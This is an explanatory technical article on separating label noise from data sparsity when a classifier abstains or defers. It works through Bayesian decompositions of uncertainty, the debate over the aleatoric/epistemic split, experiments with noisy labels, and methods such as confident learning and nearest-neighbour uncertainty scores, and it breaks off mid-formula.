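# Telling label noise from data sparsity when a classifier abstains or defers

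## Two reasons a classifier can be unsure

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as an X-ray image or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from training examples, which are inputs that already have a class name, or label. Most classifiers output a probability for each class. When there are only two classes, a probability near 0.5 means the prediction is little better than a guess, but the probability alone is not enough to tell why the classifier is unsure.

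A classifier can be unsure because of label noise, which means that training examples with the same or very similar features (the measured properties that describe an input) have different labels. Recording errors, disagreement between labellers and real randomness in the outcome all produce this pattern, although a wrong label and an uncertain true answer are different problems. A classifier may also be unsure because of data sparsity, which means that the training set has too few examples near an input to estimate the class probabilities reliably, whatever they are.

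Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but they can look up the word, while they can't find out in advance how the coin will land. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that this difference may not matter to a system that has to answer every time. It matters once the system can refuse, wait, ask someone or collect more data.

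### Two inputs with the same prediction

A binary classifier receives two new inputs. The crowded input has 100 close neighbours in the training data, 50 positive and 50 negative. The isolated input has none. For each input, θ is the true probability that an input with the same features is positive.

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about θ with a probability distribution over its possible values. The prior is this distribution before any labels are observed, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior weight of each value of θ by the probability of the observed labels given that value, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

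A uniform prior gives every θ between 0 and 1 the same weight. It is the Beta(1, 1) distribution, where Beta(a, b) has density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. If all the neighbours share one θ, observing k positive and m negative labels multiplies the density by $\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{m}$, so the posterior is Beta(1 + k, 1 + m). The crowded input therefore has the posterior Beta(51, 51), while the isolated input, with no labels, stays at Beta(1, 1).

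The predicted probability is the posterior mean, a/(a + b), which is 0.5 for both inputs and doesn't show how much their posteriors differ in spread. The standard deviation is about 0.05 for the crowded input, with roughly 95% of the posterior weight between 0.40 and 0.60. For the isolated input it is about 0.29, and θ could be almost anything. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a coin, whose predicted probability of heads is 1/2 both when every bias is equally likely and when the coin is known to be fair.

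### Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A loss relates the spread to decisions by assigning a penalty to each prediction given the true label. The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, so its expected value is the probability of error. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, so it is large for confident mistakes. The Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss that any predictor using the same features can reach. A predictor's regret at an input is its expected loss minus the Bayes risk at that input.

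Total uncertainty is the model's expected loss at an input. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if θ were known. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. It comes from not knowing θ, so more data could reduce it. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, show that this difference is the model's expected regret under its posterior.

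Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, obtain the split for a whole family of losses from one formula. Let $L(q,\theta)$ be the expected loss of predicting q when the truth is θ, and let $\bar\theta$ be the posterior mean. Then, averaging over the posterior,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[L(\bar\theta,\theta)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[L(\bar\theta,\theta)-L(\theta,\theta)]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

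With log loss, $L(\theta,\theta)$ is the entropy $H(\theta)=-\theta\log_2\theta-(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The formula becomes

$$H(\bar\theta)=\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]+I(Y;\theta).$$

The last term is the mutual information between the label Y and θ, that is, the number of bits that learning θ would on average reveal about the label. With 0/1 loss the formula becomes

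$$1-\max(\bar\theta,1-\bar\theta)=\mathbb{E}[\min(\theta,1-\theta)]+\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta,1-\theta)]-\max(\bar\theta,1-\bar\theta)\big).$$

Under 0/1 loss, the error that would remain for the isolated input is the average of min(θ, 1 − θ) under a uniform posterior. This average is 1/4, because the graph of min(θ, 1 − θ) is a triangle with base 1 and height 1/2. For the crowded input, θ is on average about 0.04 away from 0.5, so the error that would remain is about 0.46.

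| Input and loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded, log loss (bits) | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Isolated, log loss (bits) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Crowded, 0/1 loss | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Isolated, 0/1 loss | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under either loss, the two inputs have the same total uncertainty but different epistemic uncertainty. The ratio between their epistemic parts is about forty with log loss and about six with 0/1 loss. Epistemic uncertainty can also be zero under one loss and above zero under the other. If every plausible θ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the best guess is always "positive", so learning θ would not change it and epistemic uncertainty is zero under 0/1 loss. It is above zero under log loss because learning θ could still change the best probability to report.

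The isolated input has no labelled examples near it, so its aleatoric figures, 0.25 and 0.72, are averages over the prior, not measurements of label noise. If we replace the uniform prior with Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of its weight on label probabilities near 0 or 1, the same input has 0.19 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.81 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

### Acting on an unsure prediction

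Abstention means withholding a prediction, with either a fixed penalty per case or a limit on the number of cases. Deferral means passing the case to a person, whose errors and cost then count. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model predicts, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. A model that answers 80 of 100 cases and gets 4 of those 80 wrong has a coverage of 0.8 and, under 0/1 loss, a selective risk of 0.05. A rule that abstains when total uncertainty is high treats the crowded and the isolated input alike, while a rule that uses only epistemic uncertainty can predict on the crowded input and abstain on the isolated one.

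The remedy depends on the cause of the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) summarizes the usual advice that further data will not help where uncertainty is mainly aleatoric, while better data or a better model may help where it is mainly epistemic. Suppose someone labels ten new examples close to the isolated input and nine are positive. The posterior becomes Beta(10, 2), and the predicted probability rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Another 100 labels around the crowded input, split evenly as before, would cut the standard deviation from 0.049 to 0.035 but leave the prediction unchanged. For that input, the options are to find more informative features or accept the error.

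### How features and model class move the line

What counts as noise depends on which features are recorded. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap along one feature but separate completely when a second is added. Suppose a yes/no blood test separates the crowded input's neighbours in this way, with all 50 positives getting one result and all 50 negatives the other. A new patient with the first result now has 50 neighbours, all positive, which gives a posterior of Beta(51, 1) and a predicted probability of 0.98. The test has removed uncertainty that was almost wholly aleatoric, without adding any patients to the data.

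However, new features also make the data sparser. Ten yes/no features split a neighbourhood into 1,024 cells, and 100 neighbours leave more than nine tenths of them empty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding features tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can even change within one conversation. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper about chatbots, gives the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. Several answers are possible from those words alone, and no amount of training removes the ambiguity, but a follow-up question does. The uncertainty is therefore aleatoric if we treat the text as fixed, and epistemic if we take into account what the chatbot could still ask.

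How much of the uncertainty looks like noise also depends on the model. If the crowded input sits on a sharp boundary, with its 50 positive neighbours on one side and its 50 negative neighbours on the other, a model that assumes a single θ for the whole neighbourhood will attribute the split to noise. A more flexible model will find almost no noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore divide the epistemic part again. Approximation uncertainty is the gap between the learned predictor and the best one in the chosen model class, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The remaining gap, between the best predictor in the class and the best predictor of any kind, is model uncertainty, which stays until someone changes the class.

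Not everyone calls that second gap "epistemic". Kirchhof and colleagues describe one school that uses "aleatoric" for any error the best model in the class would still make with infinite data, and another that uses it only for error no model could remove. Under the definitions above, the Bayes risk depends on the features alone, so the extra error from an overly rigid model is regret. An estimate computed within that model will tend to count this error as aleatoric. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position*, a separate paper on estimation methods, that bias a method doesn't account for inflates its aleatoric estimates and deflates its epistemic ones. A high noise estimate from a crude model is therefore weak evidence of noise.

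Other fields have reached the same view of the boundary. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a model that tracks additional hidden variables can resolve what a simpler model treats as irreducible noise. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary as the point where an analyst decides to stop refining, not as a property of the world.

### The dispute over the two-way split

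The split depends on the set-up, but that does not make it incoherent. Several authors argue that it is incoherent, and they point to different faults.

Part of the trouble is that people use "epistemic" for several different quantities. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought and show that they disagree on a simple example. Suppose the posterior puts half its weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, so the input certainly belongs to one class, but nobody knows which. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is 1 bit here, the highest possible value. Another counts the models still in play and finds almost no epistemic uncertainty, because only two remain. A third measures distance from the training data, so its answer depends on how many examples lie nearby.

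Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of epistemic uncertainty. They say epistemic uncertainty should peak under complete ignorance, but a uniform posterior has only 0.28 bits of mutual information, less than its 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. They also say the measure should not change when a posterior shifts but keeps the same spread, but it is 0.04 for a uniform posterior on the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 for one from 0.45 to 0.85. Franc and Paplham reply that such axioms may not suit the task of deciding when to abstain, where the relevant quantity is the loss that knowing θ would save. This seems right for that task. In the two-point example, learning θ would remove the whole loss, so a decision-maker needs a high score. The objection is still a reason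 not to treat mutual information as a measure of ignorance.

Wimmer and colleagues' second argument is harder to dismiss. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale and total uncertainty is the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even for an outcome that is really a coin toss. The entropy formula avoids this contradiction only because its aleatoric term is an average over the model's current beliefs, which may be wrong. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) conclude that the formula's aleatoric and epistemic terms are estimators, possibly very inaccurate ones, of the uncertainty that would remain and the uncertainty that would vanish after unlimited data. They would drop the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and instead specify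 the decision, the loss, the learning method and how new data will arrive, then work out how far the expected loss would fall.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other, and the proof also depends on how new data arrive. Every training example comes from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, the label always equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The uncertainty about a label in region 1 is therefore one full bit. All of it is mutual information with the hidden bit, so it is wholly epistemic by that measure. But no amount of training data from region 0 reduces it, so none of it is epistemic if the term means uncertainty that more training data removes. A single label from region 1 would remove all of it.

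Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce. In a noisy version of the example, where a small share η of training examples comes from region 1, the sample size needed for real progress grows like 1/η. Defenders can answer that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data, and Young accepts that this restores consistency. But a system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by drawing more examples from its usual source relies on the stricter meaning, that more of the same data will help. For the isolated input, the extra labels have to come from nearby inputs, which ordinary collection may hardly ever reach.

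The distinction is kept partly for convenience. Kirchhof and colleagues criticise it but still find the terms useful for conveying a method's purpose and for choosing which examples to label, as long as authors define them. *JUCAL* (2026) emphasises that under each of the rival definitions, someone who knew the exact label probabilities at an input would have no epistemic uncertainty there, even if those probabilities were spread over several classes.

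There is also evidence that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can track different things. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the proposed method's aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.785 with human disagreement on one dataset, compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. The score tracked disagreement only where the data included disagreement labels. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Peale and Wieder (2024) prove a guarantee that assumes nothing about how the data arise. If a model is higher-order calibrated, its estimated aleatoric uncertainty equals the real aleatoric uncertainty averaged over all inputs that receive the same prediction. The guarantee does not extend to individual inputs, and checking the calibration requires several independent labels for each example,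 which most training sets do not have.

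## What the labels can reveal about their own noise

Recording errors, disagreement between annotators and real randomness in the outcome need different remedies. A second annotator will usually catch a recording error, such as a click on the wrong button. When annotators disagree because an image is blurry or two classes overlap, asking more people gives a better estimate of the annotator distribution, the share of people who choose each label.

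Neither remedy works for a random outcome. Two patients can have identical records, yet only one falls ill again within a year. Each patient lives through the year only once, so we can't collect a second label and can only compare patients with similar records.

Doubtful labels can be far more common than wrong ones. In *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, Gala cites a check of 504 skin images by a dermatologist, who judged 3.4% to be wrongly labelled and 69.0% to show the labelled condition clearly. For about a quarter, the label was possible but the image was not enough to confirm it. The labelling procedure also affects the labels. Annotators for ImageNet, a large photo collection, gave significantly different answers when they picked the images that show a given class than when they picked the class for a given image.

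### Random flips lower the reported confidence

Suppose an input's true label is positive with probability p, and an error then flips the label with probability r, whatever the input. A recorded positive is either a true positive that stayed as it was, with probability (1 − r)p, or a true negative that flipped, with probability r(1 − p). The probability q of a recorded positive is therefore

$$q=(1-r)p+r(1-p)=r+(1-2r)p.$$

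At r = 0.3 and p = 1, q is 0.7. A model that has learned the recorded frequencies perfectly will assign 70% confidence to an answer that is always right, and it can't assign more than 70% for any other input. If it abstains whenever its estimated chance of error exceeds 20%, it will withhold every prediction, including those that are certain to be correct.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q-\tfrac12=(1-2r)(p-\tfrac12)$. As long as r is below 0.5 and the same everywhere, noise does not change which class is more likely or how inputs rank by confidence. A rule that abstains on the least confident tenth of cases would therefore pick the same cases as with clean labels. Noise does harm rules with a fixed penalty or threshold, because they rely on the probability itself.

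Uneven flips do more damage. If only positive labels flip, q = (1 − r)p, so with r = 0.4 an input that is truly positive 80% of the time is recorded as positive only 48% of the time, and the model predicts the wrong class. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) use the general version of the formula, in which a matrix gives the probability of each recorded class for each true class and may vary between inputs. They show that if the correct label is still more likely to be recorded than any single wrong one, noise can change the most probable class only for inputs whose true label was already uncertain.

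Anyone who knows r can correct for the flips with p = (q − r)/(1 − 2r). But q alone does not determine r. A recorded probability of 0.7 fits an outcome with p = 1 and 30% flips, one with p = 0.83 and 20% flips, or one with p = 0.7 and no flips. Estimating r requires something more, such as a sample of expensive but reliable labels (like biopsy results), inputs whose class is certain, or a model that includes the error rate as a parameter, as some Gaussian process classifiers do.

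### Noisy training labels, clean test labels

Experimenters can check the formula by deliberately corrupting the training labels and leaving the test labels alone. Khan and Misri (2026) did this in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* with Laya, a model that reads a message and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. They trained it on 2,818 examples written by a language model and tested it on 1,065 others. In some runs they replaced a share of the training labels with other options chosen at random. In another they replaced 20% with a "confusable" option, the wrong option that models trained on clean labels rated most probable.

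| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| 20%, by the confusable option | 79.4% | 72.2% |

With 40% of the labels replaced at random, accuracy fell by about 9 points and confidence by about 40. The model went from overconfident by 6.6 points to underconfident by 24.3. The flip formula accounts for most of the drop in confidence. Applied to the clean model's mean confidence of 93.5%, it gives a mean confidence between 56% and 59%, depending on the number of options.

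Each noisy result comes from a single training run. Laya's training procedure also rescales the probabilities using a held-back part of the training data, which had the same share of wrong labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the underconfidence came from rescaling. But training and rescaling both fit the probabilities to the recorded labels, as the formula assumes.

Flipping labels to a confusable option lowers accuracy more than twice as much as flipping them at random at the same rate. Some evidence suggests that natural errors also tend toward confusable options. When a language model from another family labelled the test set, its labels differed from the given answers on 33 of the questions with named options, and 16 of those labels were the confusable option. Random flips may therefore understate the harm from real errors.

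Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, simulated 2,000 DNA sequences for each of six proteins, with each sequence carrying its protein's binding pattern. They swapped half the labels between two classes and trained three kinds of neural network to identify the protein. Accuracy on clean test labels fell from 0.93–0.96 to 0.77–0.80, apart from one run at 0.67. When they swapped only 15% or 30% of the labels in those two classes, accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.95, because most labels in each class were still right.

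The networks trained on half-swapped labels were not underconfident, as their mean confidence was 2 to 4 points above their accuracy. This also agrees with the formula, because at r = 0.5 the recorded probability is 0.5 whatever p is. The labels then contain no information for telling the two classes apart, so accuracy on those classes drops to chance along with confidence, and the best possible accuracy over all six classes was 0.83. Underconfidence requires a flip rate low enough for the model to still predict the right class.

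### Why one label per input is not enough

The formula describes a model that learns label frequencies, but a flexible network may memorise the labels instead. Feng and colleagues trained image classifiers using the exact noise matrix, which nobody has in practice. They multiplied each classifier's probabilities by the matrix before computing the loss against the recorded labels. Accuracy rose at first, then fell to the level of a network trained without correction.

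The two-class case shows why. If an image has one recorded label and it is positive, the corrected loss is $-\log(r+(1-2r)\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the model's probability that the true label is positive. This loss is smallest at $\hat p=1$. A network that can fit each image separately will therefore become overconfident even with the correct value of r, because training will push its probability for every recorded label toward 1, including the wrong ones.

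No loss function can fully separate label noise from data sparsity when each input has only one label, because two opposite explanations fit the data. If 100 different inputs have one label each, every label could be a fair coin toss, or there could be no noise and a true rule that changes so quickly between inputs that it produces exactly these labels. The first explanation gives the observed labels a probability of $2^{-100}$, and the second gives them a probability of 1. More inputs of the same kind won't rule out the second explanation, since a rule that changes quickly enough can fit any finite set of single labels.

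To call the labels noisy, we have to assume that similar inputs have similar label probabilities. Suppose an input has 100 neighbours, half of them positive, and the probability of a positive label varies by at most 0.05 across the neighbourhood. The standard error of the observed share is about 0.05. If we allow two standard errors plus the 0.05 variation, the probability at the input should lie between roughly 0.35 and 0.65. Without a limit on how much the probability varies between neighbours, the probability at the input could be 0 or 1.

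Feng and colleagues' remedies show how much depends on this assumption. They replaced the flexible network with a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network, and trained the classifier on blends of images. The linear classifier forces images with similar features to get similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy with 90% random label noise rose from 42.9% to 82.5%. But on Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, the same change lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 61.9%, evidently because similarity in the pretrained features didn't predict the clothing classes well.

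### What a second label adds

Let θ be the probability that a recorded label for an input is positive, whatever the source of the noise. If two labels of the same input are independent, they disagree with probability

$$P(Y_1\neq Y_2)=2\theta(1-\theta).$$

This is 0 when θ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.5 when θ is 0.5. The share of disagreeing pairs therefore estimates noise directly, without any assumption about how θ varies between inputs.

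Three groups of inputs can have different distributions of θ even though half of the labels in each group are positive. In the first, every input has θ = 0.5. In the second, θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the third, half of the inputs have θ = 0 and the other half have θ = 1. One label per input can't distinguish these groups. With two labels per input, the share of pairs that disagree is one half in the first group, one third in the second and zero in the third. A thousand pairs would be enough to estimate each share to within about 0.03.

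Pairs also bound aleatoric uncertainty under 0/1 loss, which is the average of min(θ, 1 − θ). For any θ, this minimum lies between θ(1 − θ) and 2θ(1 − θ). If 10% of pairs disagree, even a predictor with the exact label probabilities would get between 5% and 10% of the labels wrong. Narrowing this range, or the corresponding range for entropy, takes more labels per input, because two labels determine only the averages of θ and θ² over a group, and each further label adds the average of the next power.

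Extra labels also help in training, because a network can't fit contradictory labels for the same image with full confidence. When Feng and colleagues raised the number of noisy labels per image from one to ten, the accuracy of the noise-correction method rose steadily towards that of a method given exact information about which labels were clean.

However, agreement does not distinguish between the sources of noise. An outcome that is certain to be positive but has 30% of its labels flipped at random gives θ = 0.7, as does an outcome that is truly positive 70% of the time, and in both cases 42% of label pairs disagree. A reliable reference label could distinguish the two cases, as could annotators' explanations of their answers.

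The labels must also be independent. In Khan and Misri's data, the language model that wrote each example then answered it without seeing the intended answer, and the pipeline kept only examples on which the two answers matched. By that measure the remaining labels had no noise, but a model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. People who share a training course or an ambiguous set of instructions can also make the same mistakes. Annotators may fall into groups with different habits, and some methods try to identify these groups by clustering.

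The raw disagreement rate is the right number for estimating θ(1 − θ). Many fields instead report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and is useful for judging a pair of annotators. If two annotators each call 90% of images negative and agree on 90% of all images, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

### Training a model to predict pairs

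*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson et al., 2024) trains a model on inputs with two labels each and has it predict both at once, so that new inputs don't need to be labelled twice. If the model has the exact θ for an input, seeing the first label should not change its prediction of the second, but otherwise the first label helps it predict the second.

The crowded and isolated inputs from earlier show the difference. Both have a predicted probability of 0.5. After one positive label, the predicted probability of a second positive is 52/103, or about 0.505, for the crowded input, whose posterior is Beta(51, 51). For the isolated input, whose posterior is uniform, it is 2/3. In general,

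$$P(Y_1=1,\,Y_2=1)-P(Y_1=1)^2=\operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

where the variance is over the values of θ that the model treats as possible. A pair predictor therefore gives an epistemic estimate, the variance, along with a noise estimate, the predicted chance of disagreement.

These estimates are only as good as the model's calibration on pairs of labels. Among inputs with the same pair prediction, the predicted frequencies of two positives, two negatives and a mixed pair must match the actual frequencies. Held-out inputs with two labels each are enough to check this, which is a considerable advantage over methods whose epistemic estimates can't be compared with anything observable.

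Ahdritz, Peale, Wieder and colleagues proved their guarantee for models that are higher-order calibrated, a condition that extends the check to any number of labels. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that get the same prediction, the predicted distribution of θ matches the actual one. With k labels per input, we can compare how often each number of positives occurs with how often the model predicts it. If the model predicts a uniform distribution of θ, then zero, one and two positives out of two labels should be equally common. If θ is really 0.5 for every input, the observed shares will be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the model has overestimated its epistemic uncertainty. One label per input can't reveal this error, because half the labels are positive in both cases.

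The variance in these methods describes a group of inputs that the model does not distinguish. It can be large because there are few examples or because the model is too crude, so it does not directly measure data sparsity.

### Why a loss on single labels does not recover the spread

Some neural networks are designed to avoid needing repeated labels. They output a distribution Q over θ, for example by predicting the two parameters of a Beta distribution, and learn it by minimising a loss on ordinary single labels. The width of Q is supposed to represent the epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that minimising such a loss does not produce the right width.

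Two common designs fail in different ways. One computes the loss for each θ and averages over Q. If the true value is θ*, the average is lowest when Q puts all its weight on θ*, so the loss penalises any spread. After a single positive label, the best Q puts all its weight on θ = 1. The other design computes the loss from the mean of Q. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(51, 51) then have the same loss, so the labels can't be used to choose between them.

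The difficulty is not specific to these designs. Take any loss ℓ(Q, y) and a group of inputs that the model treats alike, with average label probability $\bar\theta$. The expected loss is

$$\bar\theta\,\ell(Q,1)+(1-\bar\theta)\,\ell(Q,0),$$

which depends on the group only through $\bar\theta$. A group of fair coins and a group of certain but opposite outcomes therefore have the same best Q. A loss on pairs of labels can distinguish the two groups, because pairs also depend on the average of θ².

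Designers often add a penalty that pulls Q towards the uniform distribution. This keeps some width, but the amount depends on the penalty's weight and matches that of a Bayesian posterior only if the weight is the one Bayes' rule implies. The proof does not apply to a posterior, because a posterior gets its width from the prior and the number of labels. The proof also does not rule out that a network's Q might be wider for unfamiliar inputs and so be of some use for ranking them. But it does mean that a low training loss is no evidence that the width is correct.

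### Image sets with repeated labels

Testing a noise estimate requires a test set with several labels per input. Accuracy can't replace this test because, as Gala points out, a model that classifies an ambiguous image correctly should still report high aleatoric uncertainty for it.

CIFAR-10H is the most familiar set of this kind. Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, collected about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Researchers can compare a model's estimates of aleatoric uncertainty with the entropy of these labels, or measure how far its predicted probabilities are from the distribution of the labels. They can also train directly on the share of labels each class received, which Gala calls an easy and strong baseline.

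Even with fifty labels, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.07 if people split evenly on an image, and with ten labels it would be 0.16. Some of the disagreement also comes from detail lost in the photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide, and from slips by inattentive annotators.

*Is One Annotation Enough?* (Schmarje et al., 2022) introduced DCIC, a benchmark of several image sets with multiple annotations per image, including plankton, sea-floor and medical images. These are closer to the cases in which experts really disagree. A method that matches human disagreement on CIFAR-10H alone may have learned little more than which small photographs are hard to see.

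### Finding individual wrong labels

Most training sets have one label per input, and their owners may still want to find the wrong ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, do this by comparing each label with the predictions of a model that was not trained on that example. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Split the data into parts, and predict each part with a model trained on the others.
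2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of these as the likely true class.
4. Count how often each given label goes with each likely true class. Where the two differ, the example is a suspected error.
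5. Remove the suspected errors and train again, giving more weight to classes that lost many examples.

The thresholds correct for classes on which the model is generally over- or underconfident. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and an image labelled "dog" has predicted probabilities of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog. Taking the larger probability would mark the label as wrong. Confident learning accepts it, because 0.55 is below the threshold for cat and 0.45 is above the threshold for dog. On ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader class.

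Northcutt and colleagues assume that every example has one true label and that the chance of an error depends only on its class. This assumption is misleading when outcomes are inherently uncertain. If patients with certain symptoms have a disease 70% of the time, 30% of them will have a correct negative label that looks like an error. Deleting those labels would make a retrained model overconfident.

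Finding a wrong label requires the label as well as the input. If labels are wrong at random, mislabelled images look like correctly labelled ones, so no score computed from the image alone can separate them. Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They flipped labels at random and measured how often a mislabelled image got a higher score than a correctly labelled one. Four uncertainty scores computed from the image alone, some aleatoric and some epistemic, did no better than chance, at 0.49 to 0.50. The log loss on the given label reached 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on SVHN.

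The loss became less reliable at detecting errors as more labels were wrong. In the noisiest setting, where nearly half of all labels were wrong, its performance fell to 0.70 and 0.86, probably because the model had begun to learn the wrong labels. The image-based scores might do better if errors were concentrated on ambiguous images, as human errors often are. But a new input has no given label to compare with the classifier's prediction, so this way of detecting errors is useful for cleaning training data but not for abstention.

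### Mistakes that noisy labels hide

Even a model that handles label noise well on average leaves a problem for the people it makes predictions about, because a noisy label can make a wrong prediction look right or a right one look wrong. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, count these predictions and call the quantity "regret". "Misjudged predictions" is a clearer name, because "regret" also means a predictor's expected loss above the Bayes risk.

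When there are two classes and the model is trained directly on the recorded labels, a prediction is misjudged exactly when its label has flipped. The expected share of misjudged predictions therefore equals the share of flipped labels, and making the model more accurate does not lower it.

Nagaraj and colleagues tested this on five clinical datasets by flipping 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels. On data on intensive care deaths, with 40% flipped, ordinary logistic regression had a true error rate of 33.2%. A loss that corrected for the noise reduced this to 19.4%, but 19.5% of predictions were misjudged under both methods. The correction did change the kind of misjudgement. On lung cancer data, it cut the share of predictions that looked right but were wrong from 23.4% to 11.3%.

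Only positive labels could flip, so any recorded negative might have been wrong. When 5% of positive labels flipped, about 2.5% of all labels were wrong, but more than half of the patients had a label that might have been wrong.

Nagaraj and colleagues find doubtful cases by generating many plausible versions of the clean data. In each version, they flip labels back at random, according to the estimated chance that each one is wrong, and train a new model. An example's score is how often the new models' predictions differ from its resampled label. In one test with 20% flips, abstaining on the 40% of cases with the highest scores gave a selective error 6.6% lower than abstaining by predicted probability. That test assumed that noisy labels were also available for the new cases, but an abstaining classifier often won't have them.

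The method also needs the noise rates in advance. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest assuming a higher rate when in doubt, or comparing the assumed rates with estimates from the noisy data. Those estimates depend on their own assumptions, so a sample of cases with verified labels would be a safer source.

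## Estimating both quantities from labelled neighbours

When each input has only one label, any estimate of label noise has to use labels from similar inputs. One way is a vote in which closer neighbours count for more. The weights also give the effective number of neighbours, which is a measure of data sparsity.

### A distance-weighted vote

A kernel is a function that turns the distance between two inputs into a weight. With the common Gaussian kernel, a training example with features $x_i$ gets the weight

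$$w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

in the vote on a new input x. The bandwidth h sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A training example identical to x has a weight of 1, one at distance h has 0.61, and one at 3h has 0.01.

The Nadaraya-Watson estimate, named after two statisticians who published it in 1964, is the weighted share of positive labels. If $y_i$ is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one,

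$$\hat p(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose x has a positive neighbour at 0.5h, a negative one at h and another positive one at 2h. Their weights are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.14, so the estimate is 1.02/1.62, or 0.63.

If all the neighbours have the same label probability θ, the standard error of $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$, where

$$n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

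is the effective number of neighbours. It equals the actual number when all the weights are equal, and is 2.3 in the example.

### Two scores from one vote

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, apply this vote to neural networks that are already trained. Their method, NUQ, works as follows:

1. Run the training examples and the new input through the network, and record each one's embedding, the vector of features that the network computes for it.
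2. Find the training embeddings nearest to the new one.
3. Compute the weighted share of each label among these neighbours.
4. Estimate the density of training embeddings at the new one, either from the same kernel weights or by fitting one Gaussian distribution to each class.
5. Compute an aleatoric score from the label shares, and an epistemic score from the label shares and the density.

With two classes, N training examples, d features in the embedding and an estimated density $\hat f(x)$, the scores are

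$$U_a=\min(\hat p,1-\hat p),\qquad U_e=2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N h^d \hat f(x)}},$$

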